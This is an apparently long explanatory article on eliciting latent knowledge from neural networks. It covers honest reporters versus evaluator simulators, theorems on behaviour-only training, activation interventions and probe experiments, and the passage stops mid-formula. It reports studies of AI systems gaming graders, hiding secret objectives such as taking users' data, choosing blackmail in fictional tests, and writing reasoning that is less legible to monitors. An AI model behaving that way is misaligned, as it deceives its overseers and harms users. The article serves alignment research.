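# Training a neural network to report what it knows: input-output supervision compared with interventions on its internals

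## Predictors, reporters and three kinds of training signal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on examples, computing a score for how badly it did (the loss), and using an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. A network trained this way to predict some part of the world may come to represent facts that its users cannot check. Getting the network to report those facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem and its best-known example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment.

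"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which restates the problem formally, gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner feeds to a human. Both receive the same data, but the human can't interpret the scanner's cloud of points, while the drone may infer from it the shape and distance of an obstacle. A network can therefore know more than its questioners by drawing better inferences, even if its sensors are no better than theirs.

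### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's vast array of sensors and actuators because the owner does not know how. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many such sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

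Footage can look good even when the diamond has been stolen. A thief may put a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond in place. In Astral Codex Ten's lay account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens. The search may also find actions that tamper with the camera, since those too lead to footage that people like. A predictor that forecasts such footage correctly, and for the right reasons, must reflect the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it would have no basis for predicting footage that no longer shows the room.

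Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a network knows a fact. The question should concern something concrete in the world, and the network should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation should correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation should be causally responsible for the network's low loss. A correlation that plays no part in the network's predictions would not meet this last condition.

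To get at this knowledge, the designers add a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer well in scenes where people cannot.

At least two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each position in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's stored positions and reports its location in the person's terms. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Friedl and colleagues prefer the term "evaluation simulator" because the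 grader need not be human.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions, contrasts the two reporters on a safe diamond and a concealed theft. With an open theft added, their answers to the question about the pedestal are these:

| What has happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
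| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it behind a screen | Diamond | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only when the camera footage is misleading. If the training set contains only scenes that people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers on it and have the same loss, so it is unclear which one gradient descent would find. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter.

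The terms "predictor" and "reporter" have carried over to language models, where one network is often both. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a model with internal features that track the truth and outputs that suit what the evaluator can observe. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a text predictor that completes a question about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", but would probably call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. The model's training rewarded likely text, which is sometimes false.

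### What the loss can depend on

Write x for a network's input, y for its output and h for its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from one to the other. In the vault, x is the footage, the actions and the question, h is the predictor's internal state, and y is the reporter's answer. The network first computes h = e(x) and then y = d(h), where e and d are the earlier and later parts of the computation. (If h covers only a piece of the internal state, d takes in the rest as well.)

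Input-output training, also called black-box training, uses a loss of the form L(x, y), which depends on the input, the output and whatever label the evaluator attaches to x, but not on h. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe behaviour as the function from inputs to outputs. They point out that an explanation method based only on behaviour will give the same explanation for two models that behave identically, however much their internals differ. A loss that depends only on behaviour cannot distinguish such models either.

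A loss can also depend on the network's activations h, giving L(x, h, y). The simplest use is to train a probe, a small model that learns to predict a fact such as the diamond's position from h without changing h. Another is to penalise a reporter for relying on certain parts of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that depend on late stages of the computation, close to the finished footage, because a human simulator has to use the footage and a direct translator does not. They consider such measures because many reporters achieve a good loss, some of those behave badly outside the training set, and behaviour alone does not distinguish them from the rest.

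The remaining option is to intervene. The experimenter replaces h with a chosen value h\* and runs the rest of the computation, which gives y\* = d(h\*). The loss is then L(x, h\*, y\*). Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention. In a causal model, each variable has a rule that computes it from others, and a hard intervention replaces the rule for h with a constant while leaving every other rule unchanged. The signal now carries information about what the later computation does with h. A probe cannot supply this information, because it may succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in the model's behaviour, as Geiger and colleagues stress. Abram Demski's entry in the ARC contest relied on changing the predictor's state so that one of the reporter's answers changes, rerunning the computation, and asking a person whether the other answers still make sense.

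ARC's basic scheme for training a reporter is input-output training, even though the reporter has access to the predictor's activations from the start, because the loss only compares the reporter's answer with a person's label. Gradient descent does pass through the activations when computing weight updates. This may affect which of several equally good reporters it reaches, but the loss itself does not favour the honest one.

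### Ablation, steering and patching

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) makes the same distinction between techniques that only observe activations and techniques that modify them. Three kinds of modification recur in the experiments on reporting.

An experimenter ablates an activation by replacing it with zero or with its average over a dataset, or by deleting only the part of it that lies along one direction. If the network then loses an ability, it was probably using what the experimenter removed, though Geiger and colleagues note that ablation does not reveal how the network used it.

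Steering, or concept injection, adds something:

h(x) ← h(x) + αv

Here v is a vector that represents a concept, and α sets how strongly to add it. An experimenter might compute v by averaging activations over texts about diamonds and subtracting the average over other texts.

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces an activation from one input with the same activation from another input x′:

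h(x) ← h(x′)

Cirillo and colleagues apply patching to an image network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The network normally labels a recording of rain correctly. They then run it on the same recording but replace the output of one module in the first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rises from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changes to vacuum cleaner. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changes the answer, which is evidence that these early modules carry the information that decides the label.

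Patching a whole layer gives it a value that the network produces for some input, though patching only part of a layer can create a combination that no input would produce. Steering can push the activations outside the range that any input produces. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an activation has the same value for every input. Patching it can never change anything, but adding a vector to it may well change the output. Steering can therefore control a network through an activation that the network never uses to represent anything. A reporter trained on such examples might learn to detect the experimenter's vector and learn little about the network's ordinary states.

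### Two things called intervention

The literature also uses "intervention" for changes to the world or to the training data. Friedl and colleagues define an intervention as giving some variables in the environment a new probability distribution. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. In one intervention, the reports come from hotter countries, so the temperature averages 20°C instead of 10°C. In another, the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. Both changes reach the network through its input.

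Geiger and colleagues give an example of a causal model that includes both the world and a network's internals. The quality of a restaurant's food, service, noise and ambiance influences the text of a customer's review. The text determines the activations of a network that reads it, and the activations determine the star rating the network predicts. Making the food worse changes the review, and therefore the activations and the predicted rating, while setting the value of a neuron changes only what comes after that neuron and leaves the review unchanged.

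The same distinction applies to the vault. If the designers hire an actor to put up a real screen, then film the result and label it "stolen", they have intervened on the world and obtained a new pair of x and y. This pair may be very useful because it covers a case in which the camera footage is misleading, but training on it is still input-output training. If they instead leave the footage alone and overwrite the part of the predictor's state that represents the screen, they have intervened on the network. A result about training under many "interventions" on the environment is therefore not, by itself, evidence about training on altered activations.

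### Honesty and truthfulness

A truthful answer says what is true, and an honest one says what the speaker believes. Friedl and colleagues define both for a question about a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o)

where o is what the network observes and Pr_A is probability according to the network's own model of the world. An honest answer is the network's best guess. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy good enough to fool the predictor, a direct translator will say that the diamond is there, which is honest and false.

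The definition assumes that the network's model contains the same variables as the world, including the one the question is about. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch as a central difficulty, since a network may represent the world with variables that correspond to no human concept.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately in language models. They put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie about a fact, and asked about the same fact in neutral terms to establish its belief. They scored honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy was strongly correlated with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased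 (−0.60). But because the test takes a model's belief from its own unpressured answers, a human simulator that told every questioner the same falsehood would be scored as inaccurate but honest.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable network that is in a position to guess Y correctly will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Evaluators can then reward honesty by rewarding correct answers, but only if they can check the truth, which they cannot do in the vault's hard cases.

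An experimenter who sets the predictor's internal state can grade the reporter's honesty without checking the truth. Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal, and the experimenter overwrites the predictor's state with one that represents the pedestal as empty. If the reporter is then asked whether the diamond is there, the honest answer is "no", even though it is false, and the experimenter can reward that answer without looking into the vault. But the experimenter needs to know which state represents an empty pedestal, and for facts that people cannot check, identifying the right state may be as hard as finding out the fact itself.

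## What training on answers alone can and cannot guarantee

The simplest way to train a network to be honest is to grade its answers. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this kind of training. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a network that earns the highest possible marks will repeat them. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, training may still produce a network that says what the evaluator would believe. How much this should worry a developer depends on the theorems' assumptions, especially the one about which of several equally good networks training will produce.

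### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues state the problem using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram contains chance nodes for facts about the environment, decision nodes for the AI system's choices, and utility nodes for the score that training rewards. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information from the arrow's source when it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision based on that information. Once the policy is fixed, the diagram gives a probability for every combination of events.

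In the weather example, the AI system receives a station's report, with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind (M₁, M₂ and M₃), and a question Q, and returns an answer D. Whether the sun was shining, Y, influences all three measurements, but the report does not mention it, so the system can only infer it. The developers see the same report and give the answer a score U. They did not see the sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

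A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow runs from it into that decision, and latent otherwise. The same fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues require the training score to depend only on variables that the developers observe, since nobody can grade an answer against a fact they cannot access.

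The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents. Friedl and colleagues treat a trained network as a map that takes a change in the environment and returns a policy. The network is robustly capable if that policy earns the highest possible expected score under every change. For example, if the wind gauge jams and the developers check answers about wind against another station, a robustly capable reporter will ignore the jammed gauge's "no wind" reading. It will answer from how often the wind usually blows and what the temperature and rainfall suggest.

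No real network meets this standard. Friedl and colleagues adopt it because of a 2024 result by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that comes close to the standard must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. A network with such a model has definite beliefs that it can report honestly.

Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty even in a system that cannot always be right. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a football referee who relies on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee is rewarded for each correct one, the best policy is always to make the call that seems most likely to be right. The referee will sometimes be wrong but has no reason to lie, though problems arise when the reviewer can also make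 mistakes.

### An evaluator with predictable mistakes

In another of the paper's examples, an AI system judges whether pieces of code are correct and a human engineer grades its judgements. Let Y be whether the code is correct and E what the engineer believes. The system scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, in some training conditions, the most probable value of E differs from the most probable value of Y, given the information o that the system has:

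arg max Pr(E = y | o) ≠ arg max Pr(Y = y | o)

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. In the proof, the agent scores highest when its answer matches the evaluator's answer, E, so its best policy is to give the most probable value of E. When that differs from the most probable value of the correct answer, Y, the agent gives an answer it believes to be false.

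Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as working or faulty, and an honest reporter can always tell which they are. If every label is correct, the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator both score 100%. If 100 of the pieces contain a recognisable type of bug that the engineer always misses, the honest reporter calls them faulty and its score falls to 99%, while the simulator calls them working and still scores 100%.

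| Labels on the 10,000 pieces of code | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| 100 wrong, with no pattern | 99% | 99% |
| 100 wrong, all on one recognisable type of bug | 99% | 100% |

Mistakes without a pattern do not favour the simulator, because it cannot predict them. A mistake with a pattern favours it only if the mistake is more likely than the right judgement. Suppose the bug occurs in 200 pieces of code and the engineer misses it 60% of the time. The simulator does best by calling all 200 correct, which scores 120 points against the honest reporter's 80. If the engineer misses the bug only 40% of the time, "faulty" is the best guess about both the code and the engineer's verdict, so the two reporters give the same answers. An evaluator can therefore be wrong quite often without rewarding dishonesty, as long as they are not usually wrong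 about any recognisable type of case.

The theorem covers only networks that get the highest possible score. Real training often stops at a network that scores, for example, 99%, which does not count as robustly capable. Whether further gradient descent would make such a network less honest in order to gain the last 1% is an empirical question. The theorem also does not determine how a top-scoring network behaves outside its training conditions. A network that answers truthfully about everything except the one type of bug would also score 100%, and would be far more useful than one that imitates the engineer on every question.

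A third possibility is that a network trained on wrong labels comes to believe them, and would then call the faulty code correct without lying. Friedl and colleagues rule this out by citing the result that capable agents have accurate models of their environment. But that result requires near-optimal performance under a very wide range of changes to the environment, whereas their Theorem 5.1, as formally stated, requires optimal performance only in training conditions. A predictable labelling error could therefore lead an ordinary network either to lie or to hold a false belief, and its answers would look the same in both cases.

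### An evaluator with none

Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which every label is correct. Let S be the set of conditions that occur in training. The theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in S but makes mistakes in at least one condition outside S. It also assumes that the training strategy might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator.

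The proof considers a network that might acquire either the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true or the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator believes. Within S, the same policies are best for both goals. Training might therefore produce an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all conditions, because such an agent does as well as possible on S. Outside S, in a condition where the evaluator would be fooled, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In the code example, this would happen on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

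One response is to enlarge S, for example by adding correctly labelled staged thefts to the vault's training data. A reporter that says what a person would conclude from the footage alone would then score worse. But a reporter that says what the best-informed member of staff would conclude would still get a perfect score, and it would answer falsely about any theft that fools the whole staff. More and better evaluation leaves fewer cases where the honest reporter and the simulator disagree. To eliminate those cases, the designers would need an evaluator who is never wrong, but Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that all facts of interest will ever be directly observable.

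Economists have found schemes that make it in people's interest to be honest even when nobody can check their private information. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why such schemes do not solve their problem. An auction works on bidders whose preferences are already fixed, and the seller has to hand over the object at the end. A deployed network receives no reward for each answer, and its honesty depends on the goals it acquired in training. Training is supposed to shape those goals so that they carry over to situations without any reward.

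### Is training indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either of them. Their proof shows that the evaluation simulator is among the top-scoring agents, even with perfect labels. If the strategy is indifferent among top-scoring agents, training might therefore produce the simulator. Whether the theorem applies to real training depends on whether real training is indifferent.

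The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but a loss that depends only on behaviour is just one part of a training strategy. The algorithm matters too, because gradient descent, starting from a particular network, reaches some solutions much more easily than others. If it is simple to translate the predictor's variables into human terms and hard to model how people interpret what they see, training with correct labels might produce the honest reporter every time. With language models, the worry is that modelling people may be easy, because they have already learned from vast amounts of text what people tend to say.

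The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. "May output" would be true whether this happened once in a million training runs or in nearly every run. Indifference also depends on what the developers know, so they could remove it by learning more about how their algorithm generalises, without changing the training.

For the same reason, the theorem does not show that access to a network's internals would help. Friedl and colleagues give an example of a strategy that is not indifferent, which continues training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. This strategy distinguishes between agents, but it does not favor the honest reporter over the simulator, since both reach the required level. A loss that depends on the activations could fail in the same way if both reporters can satisfy it. A solution needs a way to distinguish between networks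 that perform equally well on the training data. One candidate is to ablate a concept from the activations during training, so that the network has to learn a solution that does not use it. Friedl and colleagues propose no solution, but they list feedback based on interpretability methods as a direction for future work.

The paper's other assumptions matter less for Theorem 5.2. Besides the shared set of variables, the paper assumes that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. It calls the last assumption overly optimistic. All three make the developers' task easier than it really is, so dropping them would not make training on answers alone sufficient.

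Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the system's answers affect nothing except its score. This is false for the vault, where answering "stolen" would presumably bring the police. Everitt and Richens's result has since been partly extended to systems that do influence their environment, and the proof of Theorem 5.2 does not depend on it.

### Training models to confess

If training favors one outcome over another, experiments may show which. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to report its own misconduct. After the model answers a user, another message asks it for a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade does not affect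 the reward for the main answer, so admitting misconduct does not reduce that reward.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes sentences of the wrong length and puts the required word counts in brackets after them, apparently to get past a grader. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour that were unlike its training tasks. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because some answers broke no instructions. If one answer in five broke them, for example, that share would be 22%. OpenAI says that in nearly all the missed cases, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Under Friedl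 and colleagues' definition, a model that reports compliance because it has not noticed a mistake is honest.

In the experiment most directly relevant to Theorem 5.1, OpenAI used a weaker model, which the trained model could fool, as the judge that computed rewards for both answers and confessions. As expected, the answers' accuracy scores rose under the weak judge and fell under a stronger evaluator. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had not complied. An agent that maximised its reward perfectly would also have exploited any errors the judge made about the confessions, but this model exploited the judge's errors only in its answers.

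OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account, supported by evidence, is usually easier for a model than inventing a false one that will convince a judge. If this is right, training does favour honesty. But the weak judge may simply have given high marks to admissions, in which case a model that had learned to get high marks from the judge would also have confessed more and more. The figure of nearly 100% cannot rule this out, because it covers only cases in which the model had something to confess, and a model that confessed indiscriminately would also reach it.

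The explanation also depends on what the judge can check. A false account of whether a sentence has 12 words is hard to sustain because anyone can count them, but a false account of what is behind the thief's screen is easy to sustain because it fits everything the judge can see.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

In confession training, the training and the tests both concern the model's compliance with its instructions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested generalization to a task much less like the training. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and made two short dialogues from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues.

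They then gave the model long tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions that contained a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. In another, it organised a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model.

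Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective, depending on the task. Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned, but this made no difference in three of the four tasks. The model was more forthcoming if the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question, and it denied more or refused to answer if the questions were open-ended from the start. Questions about whether it had done anything harmful worked worst. Fine-tuning did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret objective.

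This is evidence against one type of evaluation simulator, a network that has learned to give the answer that a questioner who saw only the conversation would believe. Li and colleagues chose secret objectives that were hard for a monitoring model to detect, so such a questioner would probably have believed that there was none. A simulator of this type would therefore have answered that it had no secret objective. The network instead reported having one, although nothing in its training data involved secrets or objectives.

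A network that reports what a person would believe after reading the entire text would also reveal the secret objective and pass the test, because the objective was written in the model's instructions. Similarly, anyone with a school education could tell whether the assistant's first answer in the training dialogues was true. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model disclose something it was told to conceal, but it does not test whether the model would report a fact that is represented only in its activations and that no reader could work out from the text. Most experiments of this kind have the same limitation, because the experimenters have to know the secret to score the answers.

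*Split Personality Training* (2026) objects on practical grounds that both methods change the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. Its alternative puts an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model produces its main answer. The adapter cannot affect the main answer, but keeping it separate does not show whether it has learned to translate or to simulate.

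*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about what honesty training teaches. The researchers fine-tuned two Chinese Qwen models on several datasets intended to make them more honest and, for comparison, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and responses that isn't specifically about honesty. Alpaca raised the honesty scores considerably, but its responses came from a Western model. When the researchers replaced them with responses from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, the result was close to that of a model without the training. The researchers suggest that the original data may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values.

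If so, the models' answers became more accurate because the models began imitating a different group of people. On topics the Chinese models were trained to censor, this change looks the same as an increase in honesty. The two would differ only on questions that the new group gets wrong.

### Equal scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Alignment training provides more evidence on how behaviour-only training generalises, though mostly about models' conduct rather than their reports. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets meant to correct this. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test runs on average.

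Kutasov and colleagues' most direct approach was to train the model on situations very similar to the tests. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, misbehaviour fell to about 3% with roughly 30 million tokens of data (a token is a word or part of a word) and to about 1% with roughly 85 million.

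Just 3 million tokens of quite different data produced the same improvement. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

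Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared on an older version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

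Networks with nearly the same score on one set of tests can thus behave quite differently elsewhere, as Theorem 5.2 describes. But the experiments also show that developers have some control over the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues made good behaviour generalise more widely by changing the training examples, without looking at the network's activations.

Testing the models in new situations and judging the results showed which dataset was better. Developers can do this for blackmail, which they can recognise, but not for reports about facts that nobody can check. They can test whether honesty generalises from easy questions to harder ones they can still answer, and good results would be encouraging. But a direct translator and a simulator of a sufficiently well-informed evaluator would both pass every such test.

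Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models, which have learned only to predict text, on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned to play. It also means that at least some of the answers may not report what the model believes, and reading the answers is not enough to tell which ones.

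Evaluators may also be losing some of the evidence they get from reading the reasoning that many current models write out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, facts that used to be observable for the evaluator are becoming latent. Lindsey gives this change as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more work into monitoring methods that inspect the activations directly.

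## What reading the activations adds, and why it is not yet intervention

A training signal can depend on a network's activations without changing them. Such a signal can leave open which parts of the internal state the network uses, as an example with two hidden units shows. Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, y = h₁

The network copies its input into both units, h₁ and h₂, and takes its output from h₁. A probe on h₂ predicts the input and the output perfectly. But setting h₂ to the opposite value doesn't change the output, because the network never uses h₂.

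Compare this network with one that takes its output from h₂ instead:

| | Output if y = h₁ | Output if y = h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0, nothing changed | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, h₂ set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 0, h₂ set to 1 | 0 | 1 |

As long as nobody changes the units, the two networks have the same x, h and y on every input, so any loss of the form L(x, h, y) has the same value for both, however many examples are used. An experimenter can tell the networks apart in a single run by setting h₂.

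The two reporters in the vault can differ in the same way. Suppose h₁ represents whether the diamond is on its pedestal and h₂ whether the camera shows it there. The direct translator answers from h₁ and the human simulator from h₂. In every scene that people judge correctly, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so recording them during training does not reveal which one the reporter uses.

### Rules about how a reporter may read

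Several entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed rules about how a reporter may use the predictor's activations, to exclude the human simulator. ARC looked for a counterexample to each rule, meaning a possible predictor and a dishonest reporter that would satisfy the rule. A counterexample shows that the rule does not exclude this reporter, not that training would produce it. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state.

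One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the assumption that only the direct translator's answers can change while the footage stays the same. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then depend on the activations without reporting what the activations represent.

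Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a thief makes a series of attempts, putting up the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. Designers might therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot between two scenes in which the predictor's activations are close.

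This works only if similar activations stand for similar situations. A predictor might instead describe the world in something like sentences, where inserting the equivalent of "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the situation they describe. The direct translator would then be highly discontinuous, and a human simulator could easily be smoother. Forcing the predictor to use a more continuous representation may not be possible, because the world itself has abrupt transitions. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later.

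Other entrants wanted to penalise reporters for depending on too many activations. They hoped that the human simulator, which has to work out the footage, would need more of the predictor's state than the direct translator, which might need only the few variables that represent the diamond. There are several ways to impose such a limit:

- **The reporter chooses what to read for each question.** On some inputs, fewer activations are enough to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true. The reporter will be dishonest on those inputs.
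- **The designers fix a small set of activations for each type of question.** A predictor might keep a list of facts in the order in which it noticed them, so that no fixed place holds the diamond's location. An honest reporter could then not answer at all.
- **The designers show each of many reporters a random subset.** If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset that allows translation also allows simulation.

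A variation trains another model to reconstruct the footage from the activations the reporter reads, and penalises the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. ARC's counterexample to the reporter that chooses its own activations also applies here.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A compressor turns the state into a shorter code that lets a reporter answer a large set of questions but doesn't let another model reconstruct the footage. The hope is that the code keeps the facts and loses the details needed to predict what a person would believe. Compression is also one of the proposed repairs to tests that use intervention.

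But the compressor could do the simulating itself, by working out which worlds a person would consider possible and encoding only the answers to the questions in those worlds. This code would be shorter than one that supports direct translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. It would also contain people's mistakes. ARC was less sure of this counterexample than of the others, since the simplest version requires listing every possible world. ARC expected the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

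### Probes on models that give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests how well probes follow the truth in real networks, using language models trained to make systematic mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a mistaken rule when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the label for 12 + 34 = 56 is "true".

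Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe could do well in training by detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. These differ only on the prompts with Bob, much as the two reporters differ only when the footage is misleading.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a false one (0.5 is chance). The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Probes could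 not close this gap if the model were a human simulator whose activations lacked the truth, so the results are encouraging evidence that a model can keep representing the correct answer while giving a wrong one.

In later layers, however, probes sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's own questions as at the best layer. This rule worked well for these models, but a probe's loss does not favour the truth over the output. Two unsupervised methods rarely followed the output, but they were less accurate overall.

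The probes also provided a real case of the two-unit problem. One type took its direction from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier. Another, difference in means, used the direction from the average activation for false examples to the average for true ones. On the harder test they closed almost the same share of the gap, 68% and 69%. Mallen and colleagues then changed the models' activations by reflecting them along each probe's direction:

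h ← h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

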